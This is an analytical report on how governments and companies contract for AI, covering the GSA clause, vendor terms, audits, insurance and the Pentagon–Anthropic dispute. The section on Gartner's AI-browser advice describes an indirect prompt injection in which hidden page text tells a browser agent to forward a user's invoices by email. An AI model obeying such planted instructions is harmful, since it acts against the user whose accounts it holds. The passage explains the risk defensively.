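| When it applies | Contractor provides or uses any AI under the contract | An LLM processes government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental uses | Government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractor must maximise use of US-controlled models | Terms on foreign control need not flow down for fully open models or open-source components |
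| Accuracy and bias | Commercial efforts to ensure the principles | Contractor must ensure the principles | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Cost of removing the AI after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |

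Most of these changes favoured vendors, but the last one did not. It may matter more than the wording on bias, because an agency can now stop using a model without first showing that anything is wrong with it.

### What the clause requires now

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, AI agents and similar products, as well as document and productivity software with a built-in LLM, provided the LLM is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. The June draft had exempted LLMs inside common products such as word processors, but it might have covered a consultancy that used a chatbot internally to prepare its reports. The final clause does not apply to that kind of use.

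The rules on government data changed least between the two drafts. Both versions gave the government ownership of what its staff type into the system and what the system produces. They barred the vendor from using the data to improve its models or guide its sales and marketing. They also required the vendor to limit human access to the data, keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it at the end of the contract.

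The final clause added a definition of "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. For example, a thousand chatbot questions in a week about flights to a certain city could show that an agency is preparing an operation there, even though a single question may reveal nothing. The definition closely resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at a GSA listening session in July. At contract closeout, the vendor must delete the agency's documents and the weights of any model it trained further on them.

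When the clause applies, it takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. In March this provision would have been powerful, because it came with a licence for any lawful purpose. Without that licence, the clause conflicts with fewer of a vendor's restrictions and so overrides fewer of them.

The contractor must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. A separate 72-hour rule in both drafts covered security incidents, which the contractor would report to CISA as well. The contractor has seven days to tell the government after identifying a change to the model that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or that weakens the safety guardrails. The agency may therefore have been using the altered model for some time before it learns of the change. The seven-day rule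 is still one of the few terms in the clause about safety in general, and it requires vendors to disclose weakened safeguards that customers might not otherwise notice.

FedRAMP's certification stays in place when a vendor swaps one model for another. A clause described in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) partly makes up for this by requiring the contractor to use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one before the switch. The trial lasts at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, but "reasonable efforts" doesn't guarantee that the agency will get it. Zava, who writes about how organisations run AI, recommends that private companies copy the clause.

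### A chatbot from a reseller

Suppose an agency orders a $2 million chatbot through GSA to answer its staff's questions about travel rules. The agency buys it from a reseller, and the chatbot runs on a model that another company developed and hosts. That developer has no contract with the government.

Between them, M-26-04 and the final clause require the reseller to:

- give the agency the developer's acceptable use policy and model card, together with user guides and a way to report bad outputs
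- disclose any filters, instructions or extra training it has added, if the agency requests this
- use reasonable efforts to make the chatbot accurate and objective
- use best efforts to vet the developer, and keep records of having done so
- report material violations within 72 hours and harmful changes within seven days
- delete the agency's data when the contract ends and document the deletion.

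The developer's duties come through its contract with the reseller. This is a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. Because the developer hosts the model and handles government data, it has to:

- accept the terms of the clause that apply to its part of the work
- keep the agency's non-public data out of the training of its commercial models, as M-25-22 also demands
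- provide an attestation if the reseller relies on one to show compliance.

The reseller has the awkward task of getting promises from a company probably much larger than itself. Vought admits that the information an agency gets from a reseller will depend on the developer's "willingness" to cooperate. If the developer refuses the terms, the reseller can look for another model or give up the sale. Running an open-weight model on its own servers would leave it fewer people to persuade. The model's publisher would then handle no government data and have no obligations under the flow-down, but the reseller would be responsible for everything.

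The developer also decides when to retire the model. When it does, the reseller only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to provide access to the successor. In a recent case given by Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A reseller that waited the full five business days would have left its customer 54 days, enough for the 30-day trial if the replacement was available and the agency had its tests ready.

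### When a vendor breaks its promises

The government's simplest remedy is to stop using the model, which it may do at any time. It can also terminate the contract for cause and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system. In the example, the cap on that charge would be a quarter of the order, or $500,000. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft also gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination.

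M-26-04 also tells agencies to identify the relevant bias rules as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo does not name the False Claims Act, but this wording makes the Act easier to use.

The Act punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes acting in reckless disregard of the truth. The offender owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the government showed that it had lost the whole $2 million in the example, the vendor would owe $6 million before penalties, or twelve times the cap on removal costs. A private person can also sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of what is recovered. Such lawsuits partly solve the problem of information asymmetry, because a developer's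 employees know things about its tests that no buyer could find out.

However, a broken promise is not necessarily a false claim. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. Labelling a requirement as a condition of payment is evidence that it is material, but not proof. If an agency learns of a violation and keeps paying in full, a court will treat this as strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that depends on a chatbot and keeps paying in full despite known violations may therefore weaken the government's case against the vendor.

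The Justice Department has already applied the Act to product security. In July 2025 it announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities and misrepresented their security. The settlement did not establish liability. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million of the settlement.

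An AI vendor is more likely to face a case like that over its data handling than over its model's politics. Whether a company deleted an agency's files is a factual question, but a lawyer would struggle to prove that the company knowingly failed to make "reasonable efforts" at objectivity. The Act also gives vendors a reason to keep their promises vague. A company makes no false claim by truthfully reporting a poor test result, or by skipping the test without claiming to have run it.

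### Who checks the answers?

Most of the documents an agency receives under M-26-04 come from the company it is assessing. The vendor chooses its bias tests, runs them and reports the scores. Agencies can ask about the methods, which helps, but a vendor could still pick tests its model does well on. Unlike FedRAMP, M-26-04 doesn't require an outside assessor.

GSA's clause takes a better approach by letting the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses. The March draft would have required contractors to provide the tools for this, but the final clause requires only their best efforts to do so. An agency could, for example, test whether its chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a document.

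The March and June drafts let the government keep its test questions secret. Secrecy makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them. But a vendor that loses a contract over a secret test cannot show that the test was wrong. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal its methods only if it cited bias to justify acting against a contractor. That seems a reasonable compromise for disputes about accuracy, where both sides can look up the right answer, but it would do less to settle disputes about neutrality.

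Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, thinks the language on neutrality is still too vague. The final clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". McSherry told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she favoured testing for bias but did not know what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked. GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but contractors must still supply documents on those principles if the government requests them.

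Others were more pleased. Tillipman greeted the removal of most of the bias language with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticised earlier drafts, called the final version a significant improvement and a stronger basis for protecting government data. He thought a politically motivated official could still use the remaining duty of objectivity to pressure a vendor, but with less room than before. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, also saw many improvements but said parts of the clause could still keep companies out of the government market.

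The critics are right that "ideological" is a poor test to put in a contract, because two competent examiners could disagree about the same answer. The truth-seeking half of the policy is easier to defend. An agency that relies on a chatbot's account of a regulation is harmed when the account is wrong, and it can check enough answers to notice. Contractors won a more realistic requirement for explanations. The March draft had required an AI system to summarise its intermediate steps, and the coalition objected that LLMs often can't document their internal reasoning. The final clause requires a summary only of the steps that the system records, with the caveat that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

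Agencies also need people who know what to ask for and what to test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases, involving 44 contracts and agreements, at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA, which was writing the contract clause for other agencies. None of the four was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. OMB had said that agencies should share what they learned through an online repository built by GSA, but officials told GAO they were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons.

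The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, and the contracts all date from before M-25-22. But when GAO reported in April 2026, it warned that agencies were still missing chances to learn from one another about contract terms on data rights and testing, just as their use of AI had more than doubled in a year. It also found that vendors had sometimes brought AI to agencies that had not set out any requirements for it, which may leave an agency with little to test the product against. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

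### Stricter terms elsewhere

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make or help to make administrative decisions about people. A department must publish an assessment of a system's likely impact before using it, and high-impact systems need review by outside experts or other qualified people. When the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to examine and test it and to authorise third parties to do the same. The GSA clause lets an agency run its own tests, while Canada's rule also allows for an independent examiner whom the vendor does not pay. But Canada's rule applies to far fewer products, because most office chatbots are not used to make decisions about people.

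In March 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI, which public buyers in Europe can choose whether to use. The fuller version is for systems that EU law classes as high-risk, such as those used to decide who gets a welfare benefit. It requires the supplier to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the contract. The clauses therefore cover harm to people outside the contract, such as a claimant wrongly refused a benefit, which M-26-04 and the GSA clause largely leave to the agency.

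## What do corporate customers, analysts and insurers ask of AI vendors?

Private companies have no common contract clause like GSA's. A company that wants to buy an AI service typically sends the vendor a security questionnaire, reads an audit report and signs terms that the vendor wrote. Business customers now get firm promises about their data, and the events of 2023 suggest that their complaints helped. They get much less protection against bad output, and OpenAI's terms make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as sending emails or buying things, with little supervision.)

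### The questionnaire

Most of the early questions a vendor gets come from the buyer's own rules for suppliers. JPMorgan Chase publishes its rules, and its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists what changed in December 2025. A supplier must now encrypt every storage device that holds the bank's data, keep a list of the components in all its software, and verify people's identity before resetting their passwords. It must also run a programme of penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and strip identifying details from confidential data before copying it into a test system. An earlier edition, JPMorgan Chase's *Minimum Control Requirements*, extends the rules to any subcontractor with access to the bank's confidential information, much like the flow-down in GSA's clause.

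None of the December changes is specific to AI. The earlier edition's rules also cover "new and emerging technologies", so an AI developer answers much the same questions as a payroll company. Good answers, if true, show that the vendor has sensible rules for protecting data, but not how often its model invents facts. The bank may ask about that in individual contracts.

JPMorgan dealt with AI separately in a one-page letter to suppliers in February 2026. In *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, Fox (2026) told them to design their systems so that nobody mistakes the AI for a human. The systems should also be able to watermark or disclose AI-generated content, keep records and allow human oversight. They should carry the CE mark where it applies, which is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules.

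These features mostly protect the people who talk to the AI or read its output. The bank has reason to ask for them because new AI laws give it duties it can't fulfil without the supplier's help. Schneier argued that only regulation or liability would make buyers care about harm to others, and the letter is a small example of regulation having that effect. However, the letter includes no penalties for suppliers and is too brief to specify how good a watermark has to be.

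### Audit reports and certificates

A vendor can answer much of the questionnaire with a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. To test a vendor's claim that only approved staff can read customers' conversations, a Type 2 auditor might check a sample of staff accounts for approvals.

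OpenAI tells business customers that it has completed a SOC 2 audit of security and confidentiality. Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, a customer can request the latest audit reports once a year but must keep them confidential. Because buyers can't share what they learn with each other, the reports do little to inform the market as a whole.

The agreement also states that beta services have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as the vendor's other services. AI companies often release new features as betas, so the audit report may not cover the feature that attracted the buyer. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, as it does with FedRAMP's assessors and the Common Criteria laboratories.

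Unlike SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, was written for AI. To get a certificate, a company has to set an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and keep correcting the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does so. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

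This standard is more relevant to the model's behaviour than SOC 2 is, because it requires the company to consider people outside the company. But it covers how a company manages risk and sets no pass mark for a model. Two developers could both hold the certificate even if one's model gave dangerous answers twice as often as the other's. A buyer can reasonably conclude from the certificate that the company has a process for finding such problems, but should still ask what the process found.

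### Data terms

A data-processing addendum is the part of the contract that governs personal data. OpenAI's current version, in force since January 2026, lets the company use that data only to deliver the service. OpenAI must report a breach "without undue delay", a looser deadline than the 72 hours in GSA's drafts. The customer has 30 days to object to a new subcontractor that will process the data. If the two sides can't settle the objection within another 30 days, either can end the affected service, and the customer gets a refund for unused prepaid time. The refund doesn't cover the cost of moving to another vendor.

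The promises about training are stronger. OpenAI's services agreement bars it from using customers' content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* say that the company "may not train models on Customer Content". OpenAI lets customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and the education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT decide how long it keeps their data, but doesn't list this control for ChatGPT Business, which is for smaller teams. When a contract ends, OpenAI has 30 days to delete the customer's content, with exceptions for legal duties and abusive material.

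Consumers get weaker privacy protections than corporate customers. Anthropic prohibits itself from training on a company's chats, but according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup*, it changed its consumer policy in August 2025 to train on people's conversations unless they opt out, and to keep the conversations of those who don't for five years, up from 30 days. The roundup also cites a Stanford finding that nearly all the leading developers train on users' conversations by default. Companies have lawyers who read the terms, and they can refuse to sign. Business data may also be legally riskier for developers to use, but the difference still suggests that bargaining power matters.

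Some data protections can make misuse harder to catch. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic, which can include prompts and responses, to enforce its policies and limit harmful uses. It offers customers controls over how long it keeps these logs. A customer worried about leaks will want them deleted as soon as possible, but they may be OpenAI's best way to find out that one of the customer's users is running a fraud through the model.

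Where data-protection law requires it, the addendum also lets customers audit OpenAI once a year, at their own expense and with as little disruption as possible. The audit must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI is handling personal data as agreed, and OpenAI may offer a summary of its own audit reports instead where the law allows. The results are OpenAI's confidential information. These audit rights don't let customers examine how OpenAI trained the model or tested it for dangerous abilities, though customers can test the model themselves by using it.

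### Who pays when something goes wrong

Vendors accept the most liability for intellectual property claims. Both OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify their business customers, meaning they pay if a third party wins a claim that the service or its output infringes a copyright or similar right. Both companies cap what they owe for most losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the cap does not apply to this indemnity.

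Suppose a company pays $600,000 a year for a chatbot that answers its customers. If a publisher wins $5 million because the chatbot reproduced its text, the vendor would generally pay all of it. If the chatbot instead misstates the refund policy and costs the company $5 million, the company could recover at most $600,000, and probably much less or nothing. Anthropic provides its service "as is", disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate and excludes lost profits. OpenAI's 2025 agreement warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects and lifts the cap on liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

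OpenAI's agreement normally lets a customer claim only direct losses. After a data leak, the customer can also claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, if OpenAI breached its own security measures. The total is usually still subject to the agreement's liability cap.

A developer has some reason to rank the risks this way. It decides how to encrypt data and what to train on, but it can't yet prevent every false statement a model might make, and it doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to write jokes or to calculate drug doses. Still, under these terms the developer has little financial reason to make the model more accurate, other than hoping to keep the customer.

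The terms also put pressure on the buyer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, the company doesn't have to indemnify a customer over infringing output if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant filter or safety feature. This gives customers a reason to leave a filter on even if they find it annoying. Anthropic requires customers to cover its costs if a third party sues over a use that broke its usage policy. Customers can often monitor their own users well, so the requirement seems a sensible way to discourage misuse, provided they know about it.

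Neither company indemnifies customers for beta services. Anthropic limits its total liability for them to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

Large customers may negotiate better terms than these, and smaller vendors may offer worse ones. According to State of AI, an online compilation, the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 33% indemnified customers over intellectual property. The compilation gives a liability cap for Anthropic that doesn't match Anthropic's current terms, so its figures need some caution. If they are roughly right, OpenAI and Anthropic offer more generous terms than most vendors.

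### Controls on agents

These gaps matter more with agents, because a wrong action can do more damage than a wrong answer. OpenAI's terms now have a section on agents, a recent addition according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under that section, customers decide what access and authority to give an agent, are responsible for what it does and the content it shares, and must supervise it in proportion to the possible consequences. If an agent with a company credit card orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100, the company has to raise the matter with the bank or payment provider.

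OpenAI gives customers some ways to meet this responsibility. Its release notes from around June 2026 describe settings that control which apps a computer-using agent can access on Windows. An administrator could, for example, let an agent use the spreadsheet program but not the payroll system.

That division of labour is reasonable when the mistake is in the permissions, because only the customer knows whether the agent needs to see the payroll. It is much less reasonable when the fault is in the model, for example when it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. OpenAI, unlike the customer, can retrain the model. A contract that leaves customers with the cost of a model's faults could make a developer as careless as the European banks in Anderson's cash-machine survey.

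### Did the ChatGPT bans change OpenAI's terms?

OpenAI did not always keep business data out of training. It changed its policy in three steps in 2023, while large companies were restricting or banning ChatGPT:

| Date in 2023 | Buyers and governments | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | Amazon warns staff about uploading information | |
| February | Several large banks restrict ChatGPT | |
| 1 March | | Stops training on API data by default |
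| By late April | Italy bars ChatGPT, then relents | |
| 25 April | | Lets ChatGPT users keep chats out of training |
| Around 1 May | Samsung bans generative AI tools | |
| Mid-May | Apple restricts ChatGPT | |
| 28 August | | Launches ChatGPT Enterprise |

Samsung imposed its ban after its engineers uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. Carrier Management (2023) reports that the company feared it could not retrieve or delete data stored on outside servers, and that other users might see that data. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents thought services like ChatGPT were a security risk. Samsung said the ban would last only until it had created a secure way to use the technology. Fortune (2023) reports that Apple also told staff to avoid GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft.

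The banks made no particular demand of OpenAI. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023), citing one anonymous source, reports that JPMorgan's restriction reflected its normal controls on outside software and did not follow an incident. Retail Banker International gives similar explanations for Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo. It adds that US regulators had fined a dozen banks more than $2 billion over two years because employees used unauthorised messaging services. A bank fined for that would block an unapproved chatbot however its maker handled data.

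Samsung and Apple acted too late to influence OpenAI's changes of March and April. The banks acted before March, but JPMorgan's restriction became public only a week before OpenAI changed its API terms. The new API terms also didn't solve the banks' problem, because their employees were using the ChatGPT website, which those terms did not cover.

Still, OpenAI's leaders said that customers had influenced them. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attributed the March rewrite to customer feedback and to legal challenges around generative AI. Developers had long complained about the old policy. Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT* quotes chief executive Sam Altman telling CNBC in May, "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data". Executives like to credit their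 customers, but the developers' complaints fit the timing better than the bans do. The complaints were also voice in Hirschman's sense, because developers had told OpenAI exactly what to change.

In April 2023, OpenAI let all ChatGPT users turn off their chat history, which also kept new chats out of training. Regulators probably influenced this change more than corporate customers did. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) dates it to 25 April, around the time Italy lifted its ban on ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt-out and becomes more business-friendly* described it as a response to both companies and government agencies. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised a business subscription for companies that wanted more control, which seems more like a response to corporate customers.

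ChatGPT Enterprise followed in August. In *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), OpenAI promised not to train on business data and wrote that business leaders had asked for a "simple and safe way" to use ChatGPT. The Samsung and Apple bans may have made this more urgent, but OpenAI had promised a business product before either of them. It also had strong commercial reasons to build one. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI expected revenue of only $200 million in 2023, and OpenAI claimed that teams at over 80% of the 500 largest US companies had adopted ChatGPT. That figure included any company with even one account registered to its email domain. Most of those companies had yet to sign a contract, and they were unlikely to sign one if they thought their secrets would end up in the next model.

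Buyer pressure very likely contributed to the new data terms, but there is no good evidence that any single ban did. Similarly, the Air Force's well-publicised warning to Microsoft in 2002 came too late to explain a decision already under way. JPMorgan's restrictions did not last. AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026) reports that the bank now asks its roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists to use AI tools, including ChatGPT, and tracks how often they do.

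OpenAI made another change on 1 March 2023 that attracted less attention. It stopped reviewing developers' applications before launch and instead used a largely automated system to look for problems in their traffic afterwards. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of applications anyway and had become much better at monitoring. That may be true, and monitoring can catch things that a developer would leave off a form. But an application that helps people harass someone could now reach users before anyone at OpenAI had looked at it. Both changes benefited paying developers, whose data stayed out of training and who no longer had to wait for review.

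### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner published a report similar to its 2001 note, called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. An AI browser has an assistant that can summarise the page a user is viewing and an agent that can click through websites and complete transactions. Gartner told security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to the technology site Thurrott.

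Gartner objected that the default settings put user experience ahead of security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists its other concerns:

- indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the AI reads
- agents that act on bad reasoning or buy the wrong thing at great expense
- browsers that an attacker tricks into visiting a fake site and giving up passwords
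- employees who have the browser complete their cybersecurity training for them.

The first concern is the most serious. Suppose an employee asks the browser to summarise a supplier's web page, and the page contains invisible text with instructions to open the employee's email and forward the latest invoices. An ordinary browser would only display the page, but an AI browser might follow the instructions, using the accounts the employee is already logged in to. Better default settings would limit what it could do without asking, but would not help the model distinguish instructions from the text it is supposed to read. The concern about training courses is more of a management problem, since an employee who wanted to skip one could also ask a colleague to complete it.

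This advice was broader than Gartner's note on Microsoft's web server, IIS, which told only companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives. It was also much easier to follow, because a company that blocks AI browsers still has the browser it used before, whereas leaving IIS meant moving a website. But like the warning about .NET, it threatened mostly future sales, since AI browsers were new and their vendors had few existing sales to lose. APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'* quotes Gartner calling the products "nascent".

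Within weeks, the University of Hong Kong's data protection office was passing on the advice, and a UK government agency had also warned of the risks. But a warning on a university's website doesn't show that anyone blocked anything. A count of companies that did would be much better evidence.

Any effect on the vendors is also hard to identify. OpenAI's controls on computer-using agents appeared about six months later and give companies some of what Gartner's clients would want. But OpenAI needed such controls to sell agents to companies at all, and they limit what an agent can reach without making it harder to fool. The clause making customers responsible for their agents came later still. If the 2026 terms are a response to buyers' worries about agents, they are less generous than the 2023 data promises.

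A large customer can also analyze the risks in its suppliers' software. SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve* describes Opet's 2025 letter to JPMorgan's suppliers as one of the most talked-about moments of that year's RSA Conference, a major security event. Opet warned that AI agents were quickly spreading the risks of connected software, and he suggested remedies such as running a supplier's software on the customer's own computers.

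The letter puts less pressure on suppliers than it appears to, because Opet's own employer, JPMorgan, hasn't clearly acted on all of it. Eight months after Opet called for continuous proof in place of annual checks, JPMorgan's revised requirements told suppliers to assess their risks annually and verify that their controls were effective. The requirements do include constant monitoring for attacks, but that is different from continuously checking that controls work. Individual contracts may be stricter, but a supplier that read only the published rules would have little reason to expect the annual check to end.

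### Insurers and safety ratings

An insurer can make a buyer care about a vendor's safety by charging more for a risky product, as J.S. Wurzler did with IIS in 2001. So far, insurers' better-known response to AI has been to exclude it from coverage. Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These policies cover claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to practically any use of AI.

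If a company with such an exclusion uses a chatbot that defames somebody, its insurer won't pay, and the chatbot's vendor owes it at most a year's fees. This gives the company a good reason to be careful about where it uses AI, and perhaps to demand better terms. But a blanket exclusion treats every model alike, so a vendor that halves its rate of harmful outputs doesn't make its customers any easier to insure. Wurzler's clients, by contrast, could earn a discount by keeping their servers patched.

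AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is meant to restore that incentive. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. The standard covers areas including security, data protection, reliability and harmful output, and combines an audit of the vendor's practices with repeated technical tests of the agent. A vendor that passes can use the results to get insurance against the agent's failures.

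In principle, a certificate backed by insurance is better than a SOC 2 report in two ways. It tests what the agent does, and if the test was too easy, the insurer has to pay the claims, whereas an auditor who misses a flaw might only lose some reputation. This works only if the policy covers the failures buyers worry about and pays enough to matter, so a buyer should read the policy as well as the certificate. The risk is also hard to price when there have been few claims and the model may change several times during the policy.

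Public ratings focus more directly on the developer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has experts grade the leading companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and preparation for catastrophic risks. In the December 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep much more powerful systems under control. Buyers can easily use these grades, which cover harm to outsiders, a subject the SOC 2 report and the data terms mostly leave out.

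Probably few buyers use such grades. JPMorgan is a very demanding customer, but it doesn't ask for a safety rating in either its letter to AI suppliers or its list of new requirements. A purchasing manager would also have trouble using one, because the grades apply to whole companies and the manager has to choose a product. A poor grade for handling catastrophic risks doesn't mean that a company's chatbot will leak the customer list. And if all the main developers score badly, a buyer that insisted on a B couldn't buy from any of them.

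## What happens when a government buyer wants fewer restrictions?

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and from every business that supplies the military. A federal judge in California struck down most of these measures in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld one of them, an order that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

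### The contract and its two limits

Both sides accept most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

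Anthropic had written looser rules for the military than for its ordinary customers. By January 2026 the military rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which usually means weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

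Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these written limits because it could not see or block what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (as the administration now calls the defence secretary), made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI. In March, GSA included a similar demand for civilian agencies in the first draft of its AI clause, but later dropped it.

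Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He similarly worried that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

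The second argument is the reason a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. Suppose an agency can legally buy location records for millions of phones. No staff could read them all, but a model might use them to reconstruct each owner's movements. "Any lawful use" includes this if no law forbids it.

### From deadline to designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the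 government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred even a caterer at an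 army base from using Claude.

Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts. Meanwhile, Michael was still negotiating a new contract. He emailed Amodei about the latest draft on 4 March and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

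### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and challenges under each go to a different court. The first law, from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. A company challenges that decision in a federal trial court. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

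| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The designation |
| While the case was pending | The judge suspended all three measures on 26 March | The court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

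The laws also differ in whose acts they cover. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers a similar list of acts by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company that merely has a dispute with its customer.

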